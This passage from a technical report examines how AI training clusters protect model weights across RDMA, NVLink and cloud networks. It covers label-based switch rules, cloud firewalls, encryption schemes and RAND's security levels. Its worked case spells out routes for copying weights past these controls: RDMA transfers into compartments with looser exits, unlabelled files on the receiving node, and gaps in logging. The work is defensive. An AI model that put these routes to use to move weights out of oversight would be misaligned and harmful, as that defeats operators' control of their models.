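An administrator can also track a single file. Adapted from the paper's example, these two lines mark a file of weights and stop its contents from leaving the cluster:

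```
label_file(ip=Trainer1, file=/models/weights)
if match(tracker_id==/models/weights@Trainer1 && dst_ip==external_network) then drop
```

The switch drops any connection that no rule allows, so the administrator needs further rules for permitted traffic. The tag also doesn't distinguish weights from gradients, because after a training process reads the file, its new connections have the tag regardless of what it sends over them. The rules can still limit where those connections go, which is useful for keeping weights inside a cluster.

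On a connection over TCP, the label travels as follows:

1. The process makes a system call to send data.
2. An eBPF program looks up the process's label and notes which network port it is using.
3. As the first packet leaves the kernel, a second eBPF program inserts the label into it. This program runs at the traffic control hook, a late stage in the kernel's handling of outgoing packets.
4. The switch compares the label with the rules and stores its decision for the rest of the connection.
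5. An eBPF program on the receiving machine removes the label from the packet, and the agent adds the tags to the process that accepts the connection.

Sending the label once saves bandwidth, but a process might be able to open a connection, read the weights and then send them under the switch's earlier decision. The paper describes no new check when a process's label changes during a connection.

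Bajaber and colleagues tested nine attacks that went through an intermediate machine, including thefts disguised as web, email and DNS traffic. A conventional firewall and an intrusion detection system missed all nine, and P4Control blocked them all. The switch, again a Tofino, added about 110 nanoseconds per packet and carried 99.9 Gbps on a 100 Gbps port. It could hold 12,000 rules with 256 different tags.

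The overhead on the host is less clear. The paper gives it as 1 to 7 milliseconds per system call, but it also gives 8 milliseconds for an ordinary file read, which is implausibly slow. A later paper, *NETCAP* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026), reports 3 to 9 microseconds for similar programs, so the earlier figures are probably in microseconds too.

### Why RDMA traffic would have no label

Bajaber and colleagues do not discuss RDMA, but their description of the host software shows where the method would fail.

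| Step | Over TCP | With an RDMA write |
|---|---|---|
| The process takes on the file's tag when it reads the weights | Yes | Yes |
| It makes a system call to send the data | Yes | No |
| The kernel inserts a label into the first packet | Yes | No |
| The switch compares the label with its rules | Yes | It has no label to compare |
| The receiving process takes on the tag | Yes | No |

The RNIC builds the packets itself, so they never pass through the traffic control hook. The switch could still apply rules based on the two machines' addresses, or drop the packets if no rule allows them. It can also tag traffic from addresses that have no host software. An operator might use this to tag all RoCE traffic from one machine, but every process there would get the same tags.

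The problem in the last row of the table also affects later TCP traffic. If a training process uses RDMA to write the weights into the memory of a process that has no tag, the untagged process can then send them out of the cluster over TCP without triggering the rule that protects them.

A partial remedy is possible when programs use a TCP connection to set up RDMA. If a process reads the weights before opening the TCP connection, that connection has the tag. The switch can refuse it, which normally prevents the RDMA connection as well, much as the firewall at MIT Lincoln Laboratory does. If the switch allows it, the process that accepts the connection takes on the tag. Neither happens if the programs connected before reading the weights or exchanged their RDMA connection details another way.

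Combining the two designs could enforce more than either does alone, although neither paper proposes it. Bedrock already uses eBPF to learn which process owns a QP, and it gives the switch a table of QP numbers. If the host added the process's label to each entry, the switch could apply label rules to every RDMA packet, even if the packet carried no label. When a process took on a new tag, the host would have to update the entries for all its QPs. The scheme would fail if an attacker with root reported false labels.

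The network card could also do the labelling. Bajaber and colleagues suggest running their programs on a programmable card, which could add information to packets with less overhead than the kernel. The card would need a way to identify which process each packet belongs to, which they leave to future work. Their NetCap system, which ties network access to individual processes, still uses the kernel's traffic control hook and a first-generation Tofino switch.

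### Firewall rules for RoCE at Google

Public cloud customers cannot program the provider's switches, but they can use the firewall rules the provider offers. These rules apply outside the customer's virtual machine, so an attacker with root inside it cannot turn them off from there. An attacker who also steals the cloud account's credentials might be able to change them.

Google offers separate networks for RoCE traffic. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* says that these networks, unlike Google's regular ones, allow all incoming and outgoing traffic by default. Machines on the same RoCE network are therefore not separated from each other unless the customer adds rules.

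Customers can add rules through a special type of firewall policy. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage firewall rules for RoCE VPC networks*, these rules rely heavily on secure tags, which an administrator attaches to virtual machines. For example, they could tag one group of machines `training` and another `serving`, then block traffic from the second group to the first. Secure tags resemble SELinux labels in that central rules refer to them, but each tag applies to a whole virtual machine. If `trainer_t` and `server_t` run on the same machine, the firewall applies the same rules to both.

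Google Cloud notes that the firewall features cover RoCE networks for virtual machines but not for bare metal machines. A customer who rents whole physical machines has to use other means, such as separate networks.

### Security groups for Amazon's EFA

Programs can use Amazon's equivalent of an RNIC, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), without going through the operating system, according to openSUSE's *fi_efa* manual page. Customers control EFA traffic with security groups, which are sets of firewall rules for network interfaces.

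AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance* states that EFA's operating system bypass works only if the adapter belongs to a security group that allows all traffic between its members, in both directions. If 100 training machines share such a group, all 4,950 pairs can communicate freely. The customer cannot let one machine read from another while blocking traffic the other way.

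The security group can still separate one cluster from another. An administrator could put training machines and serving machines into different groups, with no rule allowing traffic between them. A customer can also move an adapter to another group later.

### How fine the cloud rules are

Providers that rent out InfiniBand machines can separate customers with partitions. NVIDIA recommends the firmware firewall against forged management packets mainly for these providers, whose customers may have root on physical machines. The provider runs the subnet manager, so a customer who wants to divide a cluster further needs the provider to create more partitions.

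| Rule | Google's RoCE firewall | Security groups for EFA | InfiniBand partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate two clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate two processes on one machine | No | No | Only with SELinux on the host |
| Allow reads but block writes | No | No | No |

These rules can stop a hijacked training process from sending model weights by RDMA to a machine outside its group, but not to another machine inside the group. Smaller groups leave an attacker fewer machines to use as the next step.

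The logs are equally coarse. Google Cloud logs an allowed RoCE connection once, when it begins, and records only the source and destination addresses. Customers cannot turn on logging for the default rule that allows all traffic, so they have to write an explicit rule to get even these records. Entries for denied packets are more detailed but are written at most once every five seconds. If two machines keep a connection open for a month and one of them reads the other's model weights on the last day, the firewall log shows only that they connected a month earlier.

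## Encrypting and authenticating RDMA and accelerator traffic

Cards and switches apply rules to RDMA traffic based on numbers in the packets, which anyone on the network path can copy. Cryptography relies on a secret key instead. Two machines that share a key can encrypt their data and add an authentication code to each packet. The receiver recomputes the code with the key and rejects the packet if someone has forged or altered it. Most schemes for RDMA use the standard cipher AES, which has a mode called GCM that encrypts and authenticates in one operation.

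### Why TLS does not fit one-sided transfers

With TLS, which protects web traffic, the sending program encrypts data and the receiving program checks and decrypts them before use. Taranov (2021), in *sRDMA*, a talk on a secure form of RDMA, explains that this fails for one-sided transfers because the receiving RNIC completes them before any program can check them.

If a process on machine A encrypts a tensor and writes it into machine B's memory, B's network card checks the rkey, which is still readable in the packet, and stores whatever data arrives. An attacker could overwrite the tensor with a forged packet, or replay a recorded one to restore an earlier version. B's program could detect either attack only after the memory had changed. Reads are no easier to protect, because B would need to keep an encrypted copy of the weights in memory for A to fetch.

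With two-sided transfers, the receiving program can check each message. But the network card cannot discard bad packets before that check, so they still use up the connection's resources, and the checking takes processor time that RDMA is meant to save.

Encryption can take considerable time. On a server with 16 AMD cores, Heer and colleagues measured AES at about 3,600 MB/s on gigabyte-sized buffers, less than a third of what a 100 Gbps link can carry. They attribute part of the gap to the way their test notified the processor of new data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) give a limit of 13.9 GB/s for AES-GCM on one core of a recent Intel chip, which is enough for a 100 Gbps link.

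An AI server may have eight 400 Gbps cards, though, which can send a combined 400 GB/s. Encrypting that much data would occupy about 29 such cores, and decrypting incoming data at the same rate would occupy about another 29. A tensor in GPU memory would also have to be copied through main memory, a step that GPUDirect RDMA removes. A network card can avoid both the CPU work and the extra copy by encrypting each packet as it leaves.

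### sRDMA

*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) extends RDMA so that the network card handles encryption and authentication. A program installs a secret key on a QP and chooses one of three levels of protection.

| Level | What the authentication code covers | What an eavesdropper can read |
|---|---|---|
| Header authentication | Headers | Headers and data |
| Packet authentication | Headers and data | Headers and data |
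| Authenticated encryption | Headers and data | Headers |

The code is in an extra header after the BTH. Three reserved bits in the BTH give its size, and a value of zero marks an ordinary packet, so the format remains compatible with existing InfiniBand and RoCE.

An authentication code alone does not stop replays, because a recorded packet has a valid code. The receiver also needs a counter that never repeats. RDMA's 24-bit sequence number is too short, since a card that sends 200 million packets per second uses every value in about 80 milliseconds. In sRDMA both cards keep a 64-bit counter, which would last almost 3,000 years at that rate. Each packet carries only the lowest 24 bits, and the receiving card works out the rest from the order of the packets.

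Keys take up scarce memory on the card, so sRDMA can store one key for a whole protection domain and derive each QP's key from it, using the QP numbers and port addresses of the two ends. According to its designers, keys and counters for 10,000 connections would take 320 KB with IPsec, 260 KB with a separate sRDMA key for each QP, and about 100 KB with a domain key. The card that Wang and colleagues tested had about 2 MB of memory in total.

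sRDMA addresses the weakness of the rkey by cryptographically protecting a chosen range of addresses within a memory region. A client can pass its access to another client, much as a process can in SADRA.

Taranov and colleagues report that their sRDMA prototype reached the full speed of the link and increased latency by less than 9%. It ran on a Broadcom card with eight Arm cores and hardware support for cryptography. sRDMA remains a research design, and the result does not show how it would perform at the speeds of current AI clusters.

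Programs manage the keys in sRDMA, whereas the operating system manages them in IPsec. An sRDMA key can therefore separate two users of the same card, which IPsec cannot do. But a hijacked training process could also use its keys to set up a protected connection to an accomplice. To enforce mandatory control, an operator would have to stop programs from choosing their own keys.

### IPsec, MACsec and PSP

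In July 2020, the sRDMA paper described IPsec for RoCE as still under discussion. According to Taranov, Mellanox first offered it the following month, on the ConnectX-6 Dx card.

*Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022) tested IPsec on NVIDIA's BlueField-2, a 100 Gbps DPU. The card's hardware encrypted and authenticated traffic at nearly 86 Gbps. Despite the thesis's title, this figure is for RoCEv2, not native InfiniBand. Diamond intercepted the traffic on a third machine to confirm that the encryption was working.

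Heer and colleagues also concluded, from early tests and other research, that the encryption hardware on BlueField cards cannot keep up with the cards' full network speed. An operator should therefore measure a particular card's speed with encryption on before planning a cluster around it.

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two neighbouring devices, such as a server and its switch. The switch decrypts each frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so someone who controls the switch can read the data. Slides from NetDev describe a system that moves RDMA onto a DPU, adds MACsec in hardware and lets Kubernetes assign the protected connection to containers.

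Google's PSP, like IPsec, protects packets end to end, but it reduces the number of keys a card must store. IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft that proposes a similar method for IPsec, describes how the device derives each connection's key from a shared secret and details of that connection, instead of keeping every key in a table. The draft lists large supercomputing jobs as one use, because each machine in them may communicate with many others. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), many RDMA cards now include hardware encryption such as PSP, which needs no work from the processor.

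### AES inside an FPGA network card

Commercial network cards have closed designs, so researchers cannot easily change how the cards encrypt traffic. Heer and colleagues added AES to their open RoCEv2 card, BALBOA. Two programs can exchange a key over TCP while they set up a queue pair, and each card stores the key and uses it to encrypt that queue pair's traffic.

Encryption did not reduce the card's 100 Gbps throughput. The paper gives the added delay as ten clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds, although ten cycles of the card's 250 MHz clock would take 40 nanoseconds. Either delay is negligible compared with a network transfer, which takes microseconds. The encryption circuit used 5% of the chip's logic, more than the 3.4% used by the rest of the RDMA design.

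This speed came partly from a weak mode of AES called ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately. Identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, so an eavesdropper could recognise repeated values in a tensor, such as long runs of zeros. ECB also has no authentication code. BALBOA shows that a card can run AES at 100 Gbps, but an operator would need a stronger mode to protect weights.

### AES on a programmable switch

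A switch could instead encrypt traffic for many servers that have plain RNICs. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (May 2026), Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues tested this on a Tofino, the discontinued switch chip that Bedrock used. The chip has no cryptography circuits, so their program replaces AES arithmetic with lookups in precomputed tables.

Each 16-byte block has to pass through the switch ten times, once for each round of AES. A 128-byte payload therefore takes 80 passes, and the 4,096-byte payloads common in RDMA would take 2,560. The prototype reached 1.9 Gbps with 128-byte payloads, while the same two servers had exchanged data at 37.2 Gbps over ordinary RDMA. At 256 bytes, the prototype lost 18% of packets even under a very light load, and a version for 384 bytes would not compile.

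Much of the path also stays in clear text.

| Part of the path | State of the data |
|---|---|
| From A's memory through its RNIC to the switch | Clear text |
| From the switch to B's RNIC | Encrypted |
| In B's memory on arrival | Encrypted, until software on B decrypts it |

Bångsbo and colleagues assume an attacker on the path between the servers and the switch, but acknowledge that their design leaves the links to the servers unprotected. On A's side, the attacker could read everything. On B's side, the processor has to decrypt the data after they arrive, which loses much of the benefit of RDMA. The switch also encrypts in ECB mode and does not defend against replayed or altered packets.

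The paper calls the system viable for production use, but the measurements do not support this for an AI cluster, because transferring one gigabyte at 1.9 Gbps would take more than four seconds.

### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

Ultra Ethernet is a standard for AI and supercomputing networks, backed by AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others. Its consortium released version 1.0 in June 2025. The standard replaces InfiniBand's transport protocol, which RoCE had kept, with a new one that includes encryption. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who wrote the specification, describe how the standard works in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025).

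Each packet of a parallel job carries a 24-bit job number, which the receiving card uses to find the right process. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* explains that a network endpoint belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints of that job, and that a trusted service creates and ends jobs. On its own, the job number resembles a PKey in that a sender who controls its card's firmware could presumably write any number.

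The optional security layer, TSS, adds keys. An operator places endpoints in a secure domain, which can cover one job or several. A management service gives every member the same domain key and updates the key and the list of members. Before sending a packet, a card performs the following steps:

1. It takes the domain key or derives another key from it, for example one specific to the sending card.
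2. It combines a 16-bit period number, which the management service controls, with a 48-bit packet counter. Together they ensure that no two packets use the same starting value for the cipher.
3. It encrypts the parts of the packet that the operator has chosen, normally with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key.
4. It adds a 16-byte authentication code that covers the transport headers, the data and the IP address.

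The authentication code does not cover congestion marks, because switches have to change them in transit. Overloaded switches may also strip the data from a packet, and the receiver cannot authenticate what is left. Hoefler and colleagues therefore forbid a network card from opening a new connection in response to such a packet.

The specification limits a card to between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets per key, depending on the assumptions about attackers. A 400 Gbps card that sends 4,096 bytes per packet would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. If many cards used the domain key directly, their combined packets would reach the limit much sooner. TSS can automatically derive fresh keys for each sender as the packet count rises, so the management service does not have to distribute each new key.

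To prevent replays, two endpoints must close and reopen an encrypted connection after two billion packets. When they open one, they agree on a starting sequence number that prevents an attacker from reusing old packets.

Products lag behind the specification. At the launch, the Linux Foundation's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* reported that implementations and compliance programmes were in progress. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a TSS circuit design that chip makers can license, and claims speeds of up to 1.6 Tbps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* expects Ultra Ethernet and RoCE to coexist for some time, and TSS does not protect clusters that still run RoCE.

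UALink, the open competitor to NVLink, has its own encryption and authentication scheme, UALinkSec. As with TSS, the scheme is in a specification, but a given accelerator may not support it, and an operator may not have turned it on.

### Encrypted NVLink and confidential computing

NVIDIA already ships encryption for NVLink as part of confidential computing, which protects a virtual machine from the people and software that run its physical host. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host kernel never receive. On Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU, the PCIe connection and the NVLink traffic between GPUs.

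Before the owner sends the weights, the hardware can produce a signed record of the software that started in the virtual machine, a process called attestation. The GPU releases its session keys only after the signatures are verified. An attacker with root on the host could therefore no longer simply copy the weights from memory, an attack that the DPU designs cannot prevent.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured the overhead of the protection by running each workload with and without it on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors.

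| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |
| Serving on one GPU, with unpatched software and default scheduling | 35 to 39% |

The figure in the last row is high because confidential mode stops the serving software from preparing the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. The software has to wait while each step's output is copied back from the GPU. With this overlap turned off in both runs, the slowdown was only about 2%.

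Each command the processor sends to the GPU also takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step once and replayed it as a single command, the factor fell to 1.04.

Training is slower for a different reason. GPUs exchange large amounts of data over NVLink at every step, and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. Software can avoid this slowdown only by reducing the traffic. Copies over PCIe also slow to about 10 GB/s per GPU, so filling a B200's 183 GB of usable memory takes about 18 seconds.

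Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling and precise timers to prevent them from leaking protected data. This should make it harder to spy on other users through performance counters, as Zhang and colleagues did over NVLink. However, encryption does not hide how much traffic crosses a link.

Asad and Grunseid took NVIDIA's security claims as given and did not attack the system. They tested only one machine and did not measure RDMA between machines, so their 10 to 13% figure does not apply to training across a cluster. An RNIC outside the protected environment must not read a confidential GPU's memory in clear text, so the card must join that environment for direct transfers between machines. PCIe has a protocol for admitting devices this way, TDISP, and Hoefler and colleagues designed TSS to work with it.

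### Separation by keys

Suppose an operator runs a training job and a serving job on one Ultra Ethernet network, each in its own secure domain. Even if an attacker in the serving job learns the job number, the memory address and every other number needed to request the training job's weights, the attacker's card cannot compute a valid authentication code for the training domain, so the training machine's card drops the request. The attacker also cannot read the contents of training packets copied at a compromised switch.

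This is stronger than an InfiniBand partition, which a card with altered firmware can enter by sending the right PKey unless a switch blocks it. It is also mandatory access control, like SELinux, provided that only the management service can issue keys. An operator could connect it to SELinux by issuing the training key only for processes of type `trainer_t`. This check would happen once, when the job starts, and the card would then enforce the result on every packet. None of the schemes here includes such a check.

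How finely keys separate users depends on who shares them.

| Scheme | Who shares a key | Does it separate two processes on one machine? |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The two ends of a link | No |
| IPsec for RoCE | Two machines | No |
| sRDMA | Two QPs | Yes |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | All endpoints in a secure domain | Only if they use endpoints in different domains |

Members of an Ultra Ethernet domain have to trust each other's cards because every card holds the domain key. Anyone who extracted the key from one card could derive the other members' keys and impersonate them. An operator can limit the damage by giving each job its own domain.

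Removing a machine requires a new key, since the management service cannot force the machine to delete the old one. Receivers accept several keys at once so that traffic continues during the change. A removed machine could therefore keep its access until the other machines discard the old key. It could also decrypt any earlier traffic it had recorded.

### Authorised senders and hidden contents

Encryption keys prevent outsiders from reading or forging a job's traffic, but they do not restrict what the job's members send each other. If an attacker hijacks a training process, the network card encrypts and authenticates the attacker's packets as it would any others. If the attacker sends a copy of the weights to another machine in the same domain, it arrives with a valid authentication code. Similarly, other controls, such as IMEX channels, determine which processes may share memory over NVLink,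 even when the link is encrypted.

Encryption can even make such a copy harder to detect, because switches lose sight of the fields that their rules use.

| Field | Ordinary RoCEv2 | IPsec | sRDMA with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the two machines | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Destination QP and operation code | Readable | Hidden | Readable |
| Tensor | Readable | Hidden | Hidden |

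With IPsec, a switch running Bedrock could no longer distinguish reads from writes or log which memory a client had read. It could apply rules only to whole machines. sRDMA leaves the QP number readable, but Bedrock's source check changes that number in the switch, which would invalidate sRDMA's authentication code. An operator would have to redesign either sRDMA or Bedrock to use them together.

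MACsec avoids the conflict because each switch decrypts the traffic, but this requires trusting every switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that MACsec, IPsec and TSS have distinct roles and that none is enough alone.

With end-to-end encryption, the checks have to move to the cards. A DPU can examine the data and apply rules such as those of Janus before it encrypts an outgoing packet or after it decrypts an incoming one. Heer and colleagues put a small machine learning model on their card to look for executable files in RDMA traffic, in case an attacker used a hijacked connection to deliver malware. The model detected 97.83% of packets that contained only executable code, without slowing the card. They trained it to tell programs from text, images and tables, which is much easier than telling stolen weights from the tensors that a training job normally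 sends.

An operator can also authenticate packets without encrypting all of their contents. sRDMA's packet authentication prevents forgery but leaves everything readable, and TSS lets the operator choose which parts to encrypt. If the transport headers stay readable, both switches and eavesdroppers can still log each request.

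## A worked case of copying model weights across a training cluster

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. As before, only `trainer_t` processes may read the `weights_t` files that hold the weights. An attacker, either an insider or someone who has taken over a job, can run code in one of those processes and wants a copy outside the cluster. Training requires reading the weights, so the operator cannot forbid the process to read them and must instead stop the copy from leaving the cluster.

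### Copy times

The weights amount to 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a link gives the shortest possible copy time.

| Route | All 2 TB | 0.5 TB, at four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One 400 Gb/s RDMA port | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Eight such ports | 5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| A 1 Gb/s exit from the cluster | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

The last column is included because a thief may not need every bit. In a report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) advises defenders to plan for four-bit copies, since models still perform decently at that precision. It adds that even a quarter of the weights might give an attacker dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each word.

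Real copies take longer. A disk that writes 10 GB/s needs 200 seconds for 2 TB, however fast the network is. The weights also don't fit on one eight-GPU server. At 183 GB of usable memory per B200, they need at least 11 GPUs, so the copy involves two servers. Still, a copy inside the cluster takes seconds or minutes, compared with hours through the exit.

The copy within the cluster also stands out less than the copy leaving it, which fills the whole exit link for an afternoon. Eight 400 Gb/s ports can send 1.44 petabytes in an hour, and a 2 TB copy is 0.14% of that. Even if training uses only a tenth of the ports' capacity, the copy adds about 1.4% to the hour's traffic.

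### The hops from storage to the outside

| Hop | What can record it | What could stop it | Checks during the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to process | Audit log on the first node | SELinux, through the label on the file | Yes, at each read call |
| Process to GPU | Audit log, but only for opening the GPU's device files | SELinux, by denying the process the GPU | No |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Link counters, which show volume only | IMEX channels or NVLink partitions, at setup | No |
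| Node to node over RDMA | Port counters, or a log kept by a switch or DPU | SELinux's PKey rules on InfiniBand, at setup; switch or DPU rules | Only in a switch or DPU |
| Second node to disk | Audit log on the second node | SELinux on the second node | Yes, at each write call |
| Cluster to outside | Gateway and firewall logs | Firewall, list of approved destinations, rate limit | Yes |

The table assumes ordinary file systems on both nodes and programs that use `read` and `write` calls instead of mapping files into memory.

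Several entries in the third column are less useful than they look. Denying a training process access to the GPU also stops the training. So does denying it the RDMA connection, unless the rule can distinguish the machine that should receive gradients from the one that should receive nothing. PKey and DPU rules can distinguish between groups of machines, but not between weights and gradients.

### The label on the second node

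The transfer copies the data without the label `weights_t`. If the receiving process writes the weights to a file, the second node's kernel assigns the file a label based on the type of the process, the type of the directory and the node's own policy.

By default, a new file takes the type of the directory that contains it. If the receiving process has the type `eval_t` and writes the weights to a scratch directory of type `scratch_t`, the file becomes `scratch_t`, and every process on that node with permission to read scratch files can read the weights. SELinux has worked correctly on both machines, but neither kernel had the information it needed to protect the weights better.

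The administrator of the second node can choose a more cautious default:

```
type_transition eval_t scratch_t:file weights_t;
```

With this rule, any file that `eval_t` creates in a scratch directory gets the type `weights_t`, whatever it contains. The administrator should also withhold the `setfscreate` permission, which lets a process request a different label, and stop `eval_t` from writing to files of other types. However, the rule also labels evaluation scores and log files as weights, so a trusted program or a person has to review and relabel them before anyone else can read them.

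Some network file systems cannot store a label for each file. SELinux then gives everything on the mount a single type, so the rule above has no effect. An administrator can mount the whole file system as `weights_t`, which protects the copy but makes the space useless for anything less sensitive.

### Separation inside the cluster and control at the exit

The kernel or a gateway handles the data at the first hop and the last two. In between, the weights can move from one machine to another without either kernel being able to block the transfer. This suggests that bypass mainly weakens the separation between compartments within a cluster, while data leaving through a gateway is still subject to ordinary controls.

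In this example, a cluster has a training compartment with no route to the outside and a serving compartment that has one because it answers users' requests. If a process in one can set up an RDMA connection to a process in the other, an attacker can copy the weights to the serving compartment in 40 seconds. The attacker must then get them out through that compartment's gateway, where RDMA doesn't help.

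Strict exit rules around the training machines give the weights little protection if the RDMA network also connects those machines to others with looser rules. The level of protection depends on the loosest exit the weights can reach.

Ordinary controls also offer limited protection. If a firewall allows the destination, 2 TB will pass through in 4.4 hours, so the copy can finish overnight. The operator can stop it at the gateway during that time only if someone has set a limit or responds to an alert.

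The argument also depends on the cluster having one owner, storage that enforces file permissions, and a gateway separate from the RDMA network. Many clusters lack at least one of these.

#### Shared clusters

In a cloud, an attacker may copy the weights to another customer's machine on the same RDMA network. That customer has its own internet connection, so the data never passes through the victim's gateway. The victim's outer security boundary is then the separation between customers on the RDMA network, which bypassing the operating system weakens.

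Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, writes that a provider of whole physical machines should assume customers can and will try out whatever the network cards expose to them. Its first clusters of this kind used RoCE rather than InfiniBand, partly because engineers have long experience securing Ethernet.

The argument therefore holds on a shared cluster only if the provider enforces partitions or switch rules from outside the customers' machines. A customer cannot easily check that it does. RAND's middle level of security avoids this problem by keeping weights off any device that other organisations use.

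Customers who use the same machine one after another face a smaller risk of the same sort. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that the next customer may find remnants of sensitive data in GPU memory if nobody has cleared it properly. Network controls don't prevent this because the data never cross the network.

#### Storage that machines reach over RDMA

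The first and fifth hops in the table rely on the kernel's file system. SELinux's file checks still apply if the kernel mounts a remote drive over RDMA. But if a program contains its own storage client and talks to the storage server directly, the local kernel has no file to check. SELinux can then control only whether the program may use the RNIC, and the storage server has to enforce any finer access rules.

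Much AI storage is object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as offering only two basic operations, PUT and GET, on whole objects. SELinux on a compute node has no label for an object on a storage server. Access depends on the credentials the program presents, and a hijacked training process has the training job's credentials.

Storage can also have its own exit. Guo and Tomlinson say that the storage systems of an AI data centre often fetch data from outside and may share models with other organisations. An attacker who can write the weights to a shared store might then not need the compute cluster's gateway. A firewall would still cover the store's external interface, so the general argument holds, but only if the operator counts that interface as an exit. Such links are likely to be much faster than 1 Gb/s, because training data arrive over them. A separate store for weights, with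 no external interface and with credentials that expire when the job ends, would close this route.

#### Gateways on the RDMA network

Guo and Tomlinson place gateways in an "access zone" at the edge of the data centre, but note that the gateway for AI requests may instead run inside the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents there. They also describe data transfer nodes, which move large datasets between external storage and fast internal storage. A gateway or a data transfer node might have an RNIC.

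If a gateway has an RNIC in the training partition, data can arrive in its memory without passing through its incoming firewall rules. To get the data out, a program on the gateway has to send it over an ordinary connection, where outgoing rules and rate limits still apply. However, the operator can no longer filter by origin, because the gateway's kernel has no record that the data came from a training machine.

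The safest arrangement is to leave the gateway out of the training partition, or to put the rate limit in a separate device beyond the gateway. An attacker who takes over the gateway could switch off a limit that runs on it.

The argument is hardest to sustain when training spans several sites. Routers can forward RoCEv2 packets between buildings, and Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model together in near real time. Such a link has to be fast. At 400 Gb/s it would carry the weights to the other site in 40 seconds, and a bandwidth limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent the training. The operator has to treat both sites as inside the protected boundary and defend the exits of each.

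### Published guidance

RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states. It based them on interviews with about 30 experts and presents them as benchmarks, not as a certifiable standard.

Limits on outgoing data appear at SL3, the level meant to defend against criminal groups and insiders. RAND would bar even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. One alternative it offers is a server where staff can run any code, but whose total output per year stays below a set share of the weights' size, such as 1%. At SL4, which is meant to defend against most state operations, a hardware limit, such as 5% a year, covers every connection out of the protected area. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

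| | Data per year | Time for all 2 TB | Time for a four-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 example, 1% | 20 GB | 100 years | 25 years |
| SL4 example, 5% | 100 GB | 20 years | 5 years |

The limit in the SL4 example works out to 25 kilobits per second, about 39,000 times slower than the 1 Gb/s exit. RAND would set it lower, because it advises operators to base the limit on an "effective" size at least ten times smaller than the real size of the weights.

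One of its illustrations is much looser, suggesting that approved researchers could each receive 1 GB of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 30 times the 1% limit for this model and more than a complete four-bit copy. An operator who adopts this quota would also need to limit the total output across all accounts.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. How much a limit hinders legitimate work depends on what the cluster is used for. At roughly 4.5 bytes of English text per token, 25 kilobits per second is about 700 tokens per second for all users combined. That might be enough for a closed research cluster, but a public chatbot could serve only a few dozen people at a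 time.

#### Where the boundary lies

RAND allows the protected area at SL4 to be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. For training, it can hardly be a single device, because the limit would then apply to the RDMA ports, and machines could not exchange gradients at hundreds of gigabits per second. If the boundary surrounds the data centre, none of the RDMA or NVLink hops count against the limit. This kind of guidance therefore allows fast copying inside the cluster and focuses on controlling what leaves the data centre.

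The same is largely true of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. It proposes "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that contain every system with direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft gives no fixed rate and assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs its owner needs to send out.

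Each enclave occupies one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Bulk data moves between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible, and list it as an open question.

Inside the enclave, the draft's design relies mainly on controlling what runs. Accelerators execute only code that the operator has tested and signed, and they encrypt everything they send over links such as NVLink. If no unapproved program can start, it matters less that nobody checks what programs send. According to the draft, however, current hardware cannot prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines operations that are each permitted. For example, a training job is allowed to read the weights and to send tensors to another machine, so an attacker could combine the two to copy the weights.

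At SL4, RAND also calls for a source code audit of all hardware used, and it names network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. These components make the only checks on an RDMA or NVLink transfer.

#### NIST's work on computing clusters

NIST has come closer to addressing bypass in its work on supercomputers. In the slides *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, Guo (2024) warns that direct memory access between nodes may bypass the kernel's protections and is hard to monitor. In May 2026, NIST published a security overlay that adapts 60 of its general security controls to supercomputers (NIST, 2026).

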